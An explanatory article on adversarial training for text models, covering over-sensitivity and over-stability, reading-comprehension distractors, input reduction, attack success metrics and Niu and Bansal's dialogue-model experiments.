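# Adversarial training for text models: over-sensitivity, over-stability and robust reading comprehension

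## What is adversarial training for text?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model more reliable by training it on inputs deliberately altered so that the model gets them wrong. Such an input is called an adversarial example, and a procedure that produces them is called an attack. The examples are added to the ordinary training data or used to compute an extra term in the training loss (the number that training is meant to reduce). The method came to language from image recognition, where a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer.

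Text models can fail on edited input by changing their output when the correct output stays the same (over-sensitivity) or by keeping their output when the correct output changes (over-stability). Researchers have tried adversarial training against both problems, mostly on three tasks.

### The three tasks

In extractive reading comprehension, a model receives a passage and a question and must answer with a span, an unbroken stretch of the passage. The usual dataset is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*), for which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to write 107,785 questions about 536 Wikipedia articles and mark the answers in the text. One passage describes precipitation as water vapour that condenses and "falls under gravity". When asked what causes precipitation to fall, the model should select the single word "gravity".

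In textual entailment, also known as natural language inference, the task is to label how one sentence (the premise) bears on another (the hypothesis). The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it false, and "neutral" if the premise does neither. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a premise from the SNLI dataset in which a person on a horse jumps over a broken-down airplane. This premise entails that the person is outdoors on a horse, contradicts the claim that the person is at a diner ordering an omelette, and is neutral on whether the person is training the horse for a competition. People don't always agree on these labels, even when nobody has tampered with the text. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), which introduced SNLI, shows a pair that three annotators labeled neutral,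 one labeled entailment and one labeled contradiction.

In dialogue response generation, the model writes the next turn of a conversation. Suppose a user on a support forum writes that a wireless card stopped working after an upgrade. A sensible reply asks which card it is, but many other replies would also be reasonable, so there is no single right output to check against. If "stopped" is changed to "started", however, most of those replies no longer make sense.

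### F1 and attack success rate

F1 measures how far a model's output overlaps with a reference answer. It treats both as unordered collections of words. Take a question with the reference "San Mateo" and a model that outputs "Fort San Mateo". Two of the model's three words appear in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both words of the reference appear in the output, so recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

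$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{2}{3} \cdot 1}{\frac{2}{3} + 1} = 0.8$$

On the usual scale of 0 to 100, that is an F1 score of 80, while a strict exact-match score would be zero. Rajpurkar and colleagues first remove punctuation and articles, then take the best match if a question has several reference answers, and average over all questions. SQuAD's ordinary, unaltered test set is no longer hard. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), systems passed the human F1 of 91.22 in September 2018 and reached 95.38 in 2020. Experiments from 2016 and 2017 start from much lower scores because they used an earlier generation of models.

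Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack produces the intended error. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, divide the number of successful attacks by the number of attempts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, count only inputs that the model answered correctly beforehand, since the attack didn't cause errors the model was already making. Some studies report accuracy after the attack instead. If a model gets 90 of 100 inputs right and the attack causes errors on 36 of those 90, the attack success rate is 40% and accuracy after the attack is 54%.

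The attack success rate depends on both the model and the attack. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) kept the search procedure of TextFooler, a popular attack that swaps words for synonyms, but tightened its rules about which swaps count as synonymous and grammatical. Its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

A low attack success rate can also mean only that the search missed adversarial examples that exist. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, rescaled the output of a film review classifier so that its confidence in every prediction was nearly 100%. Its predictions on ordinary text stayed the same, yet its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, because the attack uses small changes in confidence to guide its search. Most of the apparent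 gain disappeared once the researchers undid the rescaling.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training for images into a formula that later work on text took over. Written for text, it is:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \right]$$

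Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which training adjusts. The pair $(x, y)$ is an input and its correct output, drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of ordinary data, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such pairs. $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the attacker may use, and $x'$ is one of them. The loss $L$ is large when the model's output is far from $y$. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the altered version with the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses parameters that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average.

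The formula keeps $y$ fixed while $x'$ varies, so it applies only when no edit in $\mathcal{A}(x)$ changes the correct output. Training on edits that do change it requires a different method, such as giving the altered input a new label or penalizing the model for repeating its old output.

The objective is attractive because it offers a guarantee. If the loss is small for every $x'$ in $\mathcal{A}(x)$, then no allowed edit fools the model. The guarantee doesn't cover edits outside the set, and for text it is hard to achieve even inside it. An image attacker can follow the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) by changing each pixel a tiny amount. Words are discrete, and no word lies a hundredth of the way from "film" to "movie", so a text attacker has to try substitutions and look at the result.

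The number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the text. Yoo and Qi calculate that a text of $N$ words with $M$ possible substitutes for each has $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered versions. A sentence of 20 words with 10 substitutes per word has more than $10^{20}$. In practice, attacks use rules of thumb to search a small part of this space, but finding a single adversarial example can still take tens of thousands of runs of the model.

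### Three practical forms

Nobody solves the inner maximum exactly, then, and the practical methods differ in how they approximate it.

The least demanding form of adversarial training adds altered examples once, before training. One trains a model in the ordinary way, attacks it, adds the successful attacks to the training set with their original labels and trains again. Raina and colleagues call this the simplest and most common form in language processing. Some ways of generating examples don't need a model to attack. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used rules and crowdworkers to write distractors, sentences that resemble the question but do not answer it, and in one version of their attack appended a randomly chosen one to the passage. A fixed set reflects the known or guessed weaknesses of an old model, so it may miss new ones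 that develop in the model being trained.

The second form regenerates the examples during training, so that the attack always targets the current model. In image work this happens at every update. Yoo and Qi found that impractical for text, because the attacks use large neural networks to check similarity of meaning, and these don't fit in a graphics processor's memory along with the model being trained. They instead generate new examples before each epoch (one pass through the training data), for 20% of the training set. They also speed up the attack by using the gradient to rank all the words by importance at once, where TextFooler deletes each word in turn and reruns the model, and by using a smaller network to check the meaning. Attacking 1,000 film reviews took 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. Regenerating examples at every step is practical with a cruder attack.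 *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes training translation models on text with three alterations per sentence, chosen all at once without a search, in less than twice the normal training time.

The third form perturbs the embeddings, the vectors of numbers by which a model represents words or word pieces, rather than the text itself. Vectors can be changed in small steps, so the gradient works as it does for images. In *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (2017), for example, each training step looks for the most harmful perturbation within a small size limit, which grows with the dimension of the sentence's embedding. However, a shifted vector usually corresponds to no word, and Raina and colleagues report that other researchers blame this mismatch for the limited success of such methods against real textual attacks.

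### When the label of a generated example is wrong

In every form that edits text, changing one word can change the right answer, which leaves the "adversarial example" with a false label. Images mostly avoid this problem, since a photograph of a cat with added noise is still a photograph of a cat. Morris and colleagues give the example of "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?", which differs from Shakespeare's line by one word but means something else. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacked texts, contains a review in which the attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". A classifier that now labels the review positive is right, but the attack still counts as a success.

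In the largest human study discussed here, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people original reviews and reviews altered by one of nine word-substitution attacks. Participants gave the expected label, positive or negative, to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts, but the results varied widely by attack. They gave the expected label to 85.9% of the texts altered by TextFooler, which is not significantly below the rate for the originals. The rate was only 55.4%, barely above chance, for BAE and CLARE, two attacks that use a language model to propose replacements. This is probably because a language model proposes words that fit the sentence, and "dreadful" fits wherever "wonderful" does.

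Other figures look worse, but they measure different things. Wang and colleagues say around 90% of examples from existing attacks are invalid or ambiguous. But in their breakdown, 60–80% of the examples were removed because they failed to fool two other models or altered too many words, neither of which makes a label wrong. Of the remainder, annotators disagreed too much about 30–40% and agreed on a changed label for 20–30%. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) reports a small check on financial news, in which the original label survived in 59% of examples from one attack and 50% from another, and cautions that such rates depend heavily on the instructions given to the judges.

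Preserving a text's label is also a weaker requirement than preserving its meaning. When Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's edits preserved the meaning, the average rating was 3.28 out of 5, below their proposed minimum of 4. A positive review can change considerably in meaning and stay positive, but a passage that has to supply a name or a date probably can't change that much and still supply it.

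Edits meant to change the answer can also fail, by leaving it unchanged. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) make such edits by replacing a word with its antonym, and they give an example where this doesn't work. "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" entails that we should have some outdoor activities, and it still does after "great" becomes "bad".

False labels matter more in training than in testing, because the model learns them. Morris and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's examples lowered a model's accuracy, while training on examples from the stricter version did not. Careful researchers therefore filter their examples. Jia and Liang had three crowdworkers vet every distractor, and *LBA* (2026), a recent attack, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check examples.

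### Five levels of "unseen"

A model trained on an attack will usually do better against that attack. Yoo and Qi (2021) called this "hardly surprising" and noted that most studies of training on altered text had tested nothing else. Tests on something the model has not seen are more interesting, but "unseen" can mean anything from a new batch of the same edits to a different kind of text. The table lists five levels of "unseen", with examples for a reading model trained on passages with a rule-generated distractor at the end.

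| Level | What the test contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New examples from the same attack | New passages, same rules, distractor at the end |
| 2 | A variant of the same generator | Same rules, but the distractor comes first or contains other fake answers |
| 3 | Another attack of the same family | Added text from a different procedure, such as a search for confusing strings of words |
| 4 | An attack of another family | Misspellings, synonym swaps, or questions that people wrote to fool a model |
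| 5 | Naturally different data | Ordinary questions about news articles, with no attacker involved |

A family here is a group of attacks that make the same kind of change, such as misspelling words, replacing them with synonyms, paraphrasing whole sentences or adding text. The boundaries between families are partly a matter of judgement. A held-out attack, which is used to test a model but not to train it, can be at level 2, 3 or 4, and a claim of robustness to held-out attacks means little until the reader knows the level. Level 5 inputs may be easier than level 4 inputs because nobody has searched for the model's weak points, but they can differ from the training data in ways that no attack imitates.

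Gains in robustness can differ greatly between levels. Raina and colleagues trained their film-review classifier on examples from DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words. Its accuracy rose from 20.1% to 37.4% under DeepWordBug itself (level 1), but only from 17.8% to 22.4% under TextFooler, which swaps whole words (level 4). Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern for spam text message filters in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*. Robustness carried over almost completely to held-out attacks of the same class, but a substantial gap remained against attacks that replace letters with lookalike characters from other alphabets.

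## How do over-sensitivity and over-stability differ?

To judge whether a model should have changed its output, one has to know what the right output was before and after the edit. Chen and colleagues therefore define both failures with two functions. The model is $f$, and $O$ is a labelling oracle, an idealized judge who gives the right output for any input. Take an input $x$ that the model gets right, so that $f(x) = O(x)$, and let $x'$ be an altered version of it. The model is over-sensitive to the edit if

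$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad O(x') = O(x)$$

and over-stable if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad O(x') \neq O(x).$$

In both cases the model ends up wrong, since $f(x') \neq O(x')$. The model must also start out right, because otherwise it could meet the condition for over-sensitivity by correcting its own mistake.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with BERT, a language model common in research at the time. One entailment pair has the premise "But employers are still driving, and that's all that counts" and the hypothesis "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles, and that's all that matters". BERT labels it entailment with 99.3% confidence. When "continued" becomes "incessant" and the premise's "employers" becomes "employer", the sentences are ungrammatical but their meaning is still clear. BERT changes its label to neutral, which is over-sensitivity. When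 "Employers" in the original hypothesis becomes "employee", the premise no longer supports the hypothesis because it doesn't mention employees. BERT still labels the pair entailment, now with 99.5% confidence, which is over-stability.

Their other example comes from the task of deciding whether two questions ask the same thing. BERT correctly labels "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" a duplicate of "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" Its answer changes if "digital" becomes "digitized" in the first question, but not if "difference" becomes "sameness". In both examples of over-stability, BERT's confidence was higher after the edit, so checking for low confidence wouldn't have caught the error.

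Nobody has access to $O$, so Chen and colleagues assume that synonyms keep the label and antonyms change it, which is usually but not always true. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) instead asked people to label images of handwritten digits, and counted a label as changed only if more than 70% of the judges agreed on a new one.

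Tramèr and colleagues also point out that over-stability needs a limit on the size of the edit. Otherwise an attacker could turn an image of an 8 into an image of any other digit that the model mistakes for an 8. That would satisfy the definition but reveal only an ordinary error. Chen and colleagues accordingly allow only one antonym per sentence, while their synonym attack may replace every word.

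### Where the names come from

Jia and Liang contrasted "overly sensitive" image classifiers with "overly stable" reading models. The classifiers treat two images as different even though they look the same to a person, while the reading models treat "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as if they meant the same thing.

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, kept those terms for the failures and named the edits by whether the model's reply should change. Changing "I don't want you to go" to "I don't want to you go" is a Should-Not-Change edit. Changing "I want some coffee" to "I don't want some coffee" is a Should-Change edit, as is replacing "install" with "uninstall" in advice about software. These names suit dialogue, where $O$ can't specify a single right reply.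 For a Should-Change edit, Niu and Bansal require only a different reply, not the best one.

In work on images, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) constructed pictures with visibly different content for which a classifier gave exactly the same probabilities over all 1,000 of its categories. They called this "excessive invariance" in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) used "undersensitivity" for reading models that keep their answer after a meaningful change to the input. Chen and colleagues later found the existing names confusing, so they introduced "fickle" for adversarial examples that expose over-sensitivity and "obstinate" for those that expose over-stability.

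The term "invariance" can describe either a desired behavior or a failure. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models on specific behaviors. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), CheckList's invariance test applies edits that preserve the label and expects the prediction to stay the same, while its directional expectation test expects the label to change in a certain way. A model must be invariant to pass the invariance test, but invariance also makes a model fail on Jacobsen's "invariance-based adversarial examples". Welbl and colleagues describe CheckList's invariance test as a test of undersensitivity, although by the formal definition a model that fails it is over-sensitive.

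### Which failure do distractors expose?

The disagreement about distractors is substantive. In Jia and Liang's main example, a passage describes John Elway leading the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, the model answers "John Elway". After Jia and Liang add the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answers "Jeff Dean".

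The right answer is still John Elway. Since $O$ has stayed the same and $f$ has changed, the model has failed a Should-Not-Change test through over-sensitivity. Welbl and colleagues likewise count distracting sentences, typos and paraphrases as edits that preserve meaning. Jia and Liang, however, say their distractors expose over-stability, not over-sensitivity.

Both readings are coherent because they compare different things. The formal definition compares the whole input before and after the edit. Jia and Liang compare the distractor with a sentence that would answer the question, such as "Quarterback Jeff Dean was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII". The two sentences differ in meaning, but the model responds to the distractor as if it answered the question.

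Jacobsen and colleagues express the general point in two lines. An altered input $x^*$ can be reached from two starting points, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$x^* = x_1 + \Delta x_1, \qquad f(x^*) \neq f(x_1), \qquad O(x^*) = O(x_1)$$

$$x^* = x_2 + \Delta x_2, \qquad f(x^*) = f(x_2), \qquad O(x^*) \neq O(x_2)$$

Here $x^*$ is the passage with the distractor, $x_1$ is the original passage, and $x_2$ is a hypothetical passage in which Jeff Dean really was the 38-year-old quarterback and Elway was not. From $x_1$ to $x^*$, the right answer stays "John Elway" but the model's answer changes. From $x_2$ to $x^*$, the right answer changes from "Jeff Dean" to "John Elway" but the model's answer stays "Jeff Dean". The second comparison assumes that the model would answer correctly on $x_2$, which is plausible, but Jia and Liang didn't test it. It also requires a larger edit than the first, because $x_2$ and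 $x^*$ differ in their facts about both Elway and Dean.

Over-stability only partly explains why the models fail. In 96.6% of failures on Jia and Liang's main attack, the model took its answer from the distractor, as one would expect if it mistook that sentence for an answer. But in another version of the attack, they searched for ten confusing words among common English words, without drawing on the question, and this still lowered the average F1 of four models from 75.7 to 46.1. A string of common words doesn't look much like an answer to the question, so something besides mistaken resemblance must contribute to the failures.

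The formal reading is more useful for scoring and training. On that reading, the original answer remains correct, so a distractor example can go into the training set with its old label. Jia and Liang's reading is a hypothesis that the model has not yet learned to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it.

### Input reduction

Early evidence of over-stability in text models came from deleting words. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used a procedure called input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. They define the importance of the word $x_i$ as the confidence the model loses without it:

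$$g(x_i \mid x) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{-i})$$

where $y$ is the model's original prediction, $p$ is the probability the model gives it, and $x_{-i}$ is the input without that word. (In practice they estimate this from the gradient, the same shortcut that Yoo and Qi use.) To find even shorter inputs, they also let the search remove words that were merely among the least important.

Surprisingly, the surviving words were mostly not the ones that carry the question's meaning. In one SQuAD passage, Nikola Tesla uses money from John Jacob Astor IV to fund his Colorado Springs experiments. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to the single word "did", the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Reduced questions in SQuAD averaged 2.27 words, and reduced hypotheses in SNLI averaged 1.50.

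Unlike the model, people struggled with the reduced questions. On SQuAD questions that the model had answered correctly, crowdworkers' F1 fell from 80.58 with the full question to 31.72 with the reduced one. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) similarly found that question-answering systems relied too heavily on a few words of the question when other words should have mattered, and it built attacks that exploited this weakness.

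Whether input reduction shows over-stability in the strict sense depends on how the oracle $O$ treats nonsensical inputs. Tramèr and colleagues let their oracle assign inputs that nobody could label to a "garbage class", which their definition of over-stability excludes. The reduced question "did" surely belongs in that class. Welbl and colleagues similarly say it is unclear how a model should behave on such unnatural text. Every question in the original SQuAD dataset has an answer in the passage, so the model also had no way to decline to answer and could at most have become less confident.

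Some of the examples are clearer, though. One passage names the practice sites of two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, and the question asks where the Broncos practiced. The first word removed from the question was "Broncos". Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence stayed at around 0.9. In an SNLI example, the premise describes a man and a woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis that two men are dancing there was reduced to "dancing". The model still predicted contradiction, although the premise supports "dancing" when read as a claim.

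Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by training the models further to spread their probability over many outputs when given a reduced input. Reduced SQuAD questions then averaged 4.97 words instead of 2.27, and accuracy on ordinary questions rose slightly, from 77.41% to 78.03%. This suggests that the models were overconfident partly because their training had never included inputs that warranted low confidence.

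### Why one score cannot reveal both failures

A model that gives the same output to every input passes every Should-Not-Change test and fails every Should-Change test. A model that changes its output after every edit does the reverse. If a benchmark contains equal numbers of both tests and reports the average, both models score 50%, as does a model that passes half the tests of each kind. Accuracy on ordinary data would expose the model with the constant output, but not a competent model that is over-stable. Training that rewards only stability could make a model over-stable.

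In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) ran both kinds of test on six models current in mid-2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They altered the descriptions of 50 programming exercises and checked whether the resulting code still passed the original tests. When they progressively deleted words from the description, the code passed in 85% of cases. When they reversed a key word, such as "max" to "min", the code should have failed, but it failed in only 54% of cases. These models would have scored well on a test of steadiness alone.

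The paper reports deleting up to 90% of the text, but the procedure it describes, removing 10% of the remaining words ten times, would delete only about 65%. The models also still received the name of the function they had to write, which can reveal the task. The 54% figure probably overstates how often the models adapted to the change, because code can also fail the original tests by being incorrect, and 8% to 15% of the exercises were unsolved before any edit.

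Accuracy can hide over-sensitivity too, because an edit that breaks some answers may correct others by chance. *perturber* (2026) reports that, on multiple-choice science questions, swapping in easily confused words left every model's accuracy about the same but changed around fifty of its answers.

Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, found the same pattern in logic problems. They made edits such as replacing "or" with "and", and used a symbolic solver as the oracle to check whether the right answer had changed. With edits that preserved the answer, the accuracy of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, barely changed on one set of problems (81.2% before and 82.1% after one or two edits). Yet 16% of its answers switched between right and wrong after one edit, and 27% after two. These rates are rough because they seem to cover only the problems that allowed the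 edits, and they match counts of just 11 out of 68 and 7 out of 26.

When the edits changed the right answer, Gemma 3 27B repeated its old answer in 28% of cases. The smaller Qwen3-4B did so in only 16%, so it looks less over-stable, but its accuracy fell by 23 percentage points, about as much as Gemma's. Apparently, it often responded to the edits with a different wrong answer. A Should-Change test that checks only whether the output is different would count those answers as successes.

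## What does adversarial training do for dialogue models?

Niu and Bansal trained dialogue models against over-sensitivity and over-stability, and found that Should-Not-Change and Should-Change edits need different training losses. Their results are harder to interpret than results on reading comprehension, because the reply should be different after a Should-Change edit, but the edit doesn't determine what the new reply should be.

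### The Ubuntu task

The main task was technical support for Ubuntu, a free operating system. The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus contains a million two-person conversations from chat logs. To score a reply, an automatic procedure extracts its technical verbs, such as "download" and "install", and its technical nouns, such as "root" and "web". Activity F1 measures how far the verbs overlap with the verbs in the reply a person actually gave. Entity F1 does the same for the nouns.

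The main model, VHRED, had very low scores, 5.94 for activities and 3.52 for entities, though these were better than earlier published results. A reply can be helpful without sharing any technical words with the reply in the log, so these scores are better for comparing models than for judging how good any of them is.

VHRED processes a conversation at two levels, first the words in each utterance and then the sequence of utterances, and uses a random variable to make its replies more varied. The second model, Reranking-RL, scored 5.67 and 3.73 and uses reinforcement learning to avoid dull replies. During training it samples a reply $G$ to one conversation, then computes how probable the same reply would be after an unrelated conversation $S_R$. The reward is $-\log P(G \mid S_R)$, so a stock reply like "I don't know" gets a low reward because it is probable after almost any conversation.

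### Seven edits

Niu and Bansal edited the conversation so far but did not change the reference reply. They call the two kinds of paraphrasing "Data-Level" and "Generative-Level", but the table uses plainer names.

| Edit | Should the reply change? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random Swap | No | "reinstall Windows" → "Windows reinstall" |
| Stopword Dropout | No | "Ben ate the carrot" → "Ben ate carrot" |
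| Dictionary paraphrasing | No | "She bought a bike" → "She purchased a bicycle" |
| Neural paraphrasing | No | "How old are you" → "What's your age" |
| Grammar Errors | No | "how to install it" → "how to installs it" |
| Add Negation | Yes | "suggest you reinstall grub" → "suggest you don't reinstall grub" |
| Antonym | Yes | "You need to install Ubuntu" → "You need to uninstall Ubuntu" |

These edits imitate how a hurried user might write, so they are a fairly mild test. Unlike TextFooler's substitutions, they don't depend on the model's output.

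The adversarial edits are also imperfect. The neural paraphraser shortened "download latest compat-wireless and compile" to "download latest and compile", which drops the name of the software. Crowdworkers rated its paraphrases 3.26 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.54 for pairs from its training data. One Antonym edit turned "depends on" into "depends off", which is nonsense and hardly changes the meaning.

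### Why the two kinds of edit need different losses

The original reply is still good after a Should-Not-Change edit. Niu and Bansal therefore paired the edited conversation with the original reply and continued training an existing model with the usual maximum-likelihood loss, which makes the original reply more probable.

The same procedure would backfire for a Should-Change edit. It would teach the model to bring coffee to someone who has just said they don't want any. Nor can one simply substitute the right reply, since the chat log doesn't contain one for the edited conversation. Niu and Bansal instead kept the likelihood loss on the normal conversation and added a max-margin term, which penalizes the model if the old reply remains almost as probable after the edit:

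$$L = -\sum_i \log P(t_i \mid s_i) + \alpha \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; M + \log P(t_i \mid a_i) - \log P(t_i \mid s_i)\bigr)$$

Here $s_i$ is the normal conversation, $a_i$ the edited one and $t_i$ the original reply. The weight $\alpha$ is 1 and the margin $M$ is 0.1. (The published formula lacks the minus sign in front of the first term, the likelihood loss. Minimizing that version would make the reference replies less probable.)

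Suppose the original reply has a log-probability of −20.00 after the normal conversation and −20.05 after the edited one. The penalty is

$$\max(0,\; 0.1 - 20.05 + 20.00) = 0.05.$$

The max-margin term disappears once the reply's log-probability after the edited conversation falls to −20.10. The reply then has to be only about 10.5% more probable after the normal conversation than after the edited one ($e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$), which is a weak requirement for an entire reply. The term also doesn't specify where the lost probability should go, so a sensible new reply and an irrelevant one can satisfy it equally well.

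A model already trained on the normal conversations usually satisfies this condition for the reference reply, so it has nothing to learn. Training from scratch would avoid the problem but took several days per edit. Niu and Bansal therefore replaced $t_i$ in the max-margin term with the reply the model currently produces when it picks the most probable word at each step. The penalty then applies to the model's own reply, which changes as training proceeds.

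### Results on Ubuntu

The table lists VHRED's activity F1 and entity F1, in that order. The baseline, VHRED before adversarial training, scores 5.94 and 3.52 on normal input.

| Training and attack | Normal input, after training | Edited input, before training | Edited input, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Swap | 6.42, 3.74 | 6.10, 3.42 | 6.47, 3.64 |
| Stopword Dropout | 6.29, 3.71 | 5.49, 3.44 | 6.23, 3.82 |
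| Dictionary paraphrasing | 6.32, 3.87 | 5.38, 3.18 | 6.39, 3.83 |
| Neural paraphrasing | 6.11, 3.66 | 4.25, 2.48 | 5.89, 3.60 |
| Grammar Errors | 6.05, 3.69 | 5.60, 3.09 | 5.93, 3.67 |
| All five Should-Not-Change edits | 6.74, 3.97 | – | – |
| Add Negation | 6.07, 3.46 | 6.06, 3.42 | 5.01, 3.12 |
| Antonym | 5.98, 3.56 | 5.85, 3.56 | 5.43, 3.43 |

Neural paraphrasing lowered scores the most, although part of the drop probably reflects information that the paraphraser lost. Adversarial training restored the scores to about the baseline. Reranking-RL recovered less. Neural paraphrasing lowered its scores to 4.47 and 2.63, and adversarial training raised them only to 5.30 and 3.35.

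More surprisingly, training on Should-Not-Change edits also improved replies to normal input. Training on all five kinds of edit at once raised both of VHRED's scores by about 13%. Morris and colleagues saw the opposite when they trained classifiers on TextFooler's examples. The results may differ because support chats often contain dropped words and bad grammar, so these edits resemble the dialogue model's normal input.

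For Should-Change edits, training should instead lower the scores on edited input. VHRED's scores barely moved when Add Negation changed the conversation, which Niu and Bansal took as evidence that the model was ignoring the change. After training, its scores on the edited input fell from 6.06 and 3.42 to 5.01 and 3.12, while its scores on normal input held steady. Antonym training had a smaller effect. Niu and Bansal write that both scores fell significantly for both models, but their table marks only the drop in the activity score as significant for VHRED.

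Should-Change training sometimes also improved results on normal input. After training on Add Negation, Reranking-RL's two scores rose from 5.67 and 3.73 to 6.10 and 3.93. To check whether the max-margin loss alone was responsible, Niu and Bansal repeated the training with random conversations instead of the edited ones and found no significant change in either model.

This control is weaker than it looks because a reply to one conversation is usually far less probable after a random one, so the margin would mostly be satisfied from the start and the penalty would be zero. The control does rule out an effect from merely adding the term to the loss. But it can't show whether the edits mattered because they changed the meaning or because the edited conversations closely resembled the originals. Separating the two would require applying the same loss to edits that are just as small but preserve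 meaning.

### Different replies, not necessarily better ones

A lower F1 after a Should-Change edit shows that the reply moved away from the old reference, but not that the new reply makes sense. In one conversation, a user suggests reinstalling grub, the program that starts the operating system. VHRED replied "I have a Windows XP partition, and I want to install Ubuntu on it", and gave the same reply when the user advised against reinstalling grub. After adversarial training, its reply to the negated advice was "I don't know how to do that", said twice in a row. This counts as an improvement when measured by F1. A model could therefore lower its F1 by saying it doesn't know whenever the input contains the word "not".

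The evidence that VHRED was over-stable to begin with is also mixed. Replies can change without changing the average F1, especially when most of them share no technical words with the reference. Niu and Bansal also measured the cosine similarity between the average embeddings of the replies before and after each edit, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. VHRED's replies changed about as much when the edit only scrambled the word order (similarity 0.71 for Random Swap) as when it reversed the advice (0.69 for Add Negation). VHRED therefore seems to respond to edits, but with little sensitivity to their meaning.

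The robustness tests are also narrow, because each trained model was tested only on new examples of the edit it had trained on (level 1 in the earlier table of unseen attacks). For the model trained on all five Should-Not-Change edits, scores are reported only on normal input. The experiments therefore don't show whether training on swapped words helps with bad grammar, or whether training on negation makes a model more sensitive to harmless edits. No single model was trained on both harmless and meaning-changing edits, although later contrastive methods do this.

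Niu and Bansal also asked crowdworkers to compare replies from VHRED before and after adversarial training, with 100 comparisons for each trained model. The model trained on all five Should-Not-Change edits won 49 and lost 28, with the rest tied. Two models lost to the baseline. The model trained on dictionary paraphrasing won 37 and lost 41, even though it had the highest entity F1 of any single-edit model on normal input, and the Add Negation model won 34 and lost 41. Only the combined model's lead is clearly larger than one would expect from chance, which could easily explain both losses and most of the other models' smaller wins.

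The crowdworkers could judge whether a reply sounded natural, but most weren't experts on Ubuntu. They also rated only replies to normal input. Ratings of replies to negated messages would have been the most useful evidence for Should-Change training.

### A dialogue task that barely needs language

Niu and Bansal also attacked DynoNet, a model for a cooperative game from the CoCoA dataset. Two bots each have a private list of entries, and exactly one entry appears on both lists. The bots look for it by exchanging messages or selecting entries, and each bot can see the other's selections. A wrong selection doesn't end the game.

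The edits that worked on Ubuntu had no effect here, so the researchers tried cruder ones.

| Messages | Games completed | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94% | 16.06 |
| All words random | 82% | 22.87 |
| Random words, but entity names kept | 95% | 17.19 |
| Misleading entity names | 77% | 24.11 |

The bots could replace everything in their messages except names with random words and complete as many games as before. Without any usable messages, they still found the shared entry in 82% of games by tracking each other's selections. Niu and Bansal conclude that the bots use nothing in each other's messages except the names.

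Scrambling the messages doesn't change which entry is shared, so a bot that still finds it is right, and the result isn't over-stability in the strict sense. The problem is with the benchmark, where a bot can reach a high completion rate with almost no understanding of language.

Adversarial training wouldn't have helped. Any sensible reply is already very improbable after random words, so the max-margin penalty would be zero. Training on misleading names would be worse, because a bot can't distinguish which names are misleading and would learn to ignore names that match its own list, even though it needs those names to find the shared entry.

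### Making the model robust through its vocabulary

Some over-sensitivity comes from how a model represents words. VHRED stored "cake" and "cakes" as unrelated items, so a small grammatical error could look like a different word. Niu and Bansal built a version that uses byte pair encoding, which splits rarer words into common pieces, such as "show" and "ing".

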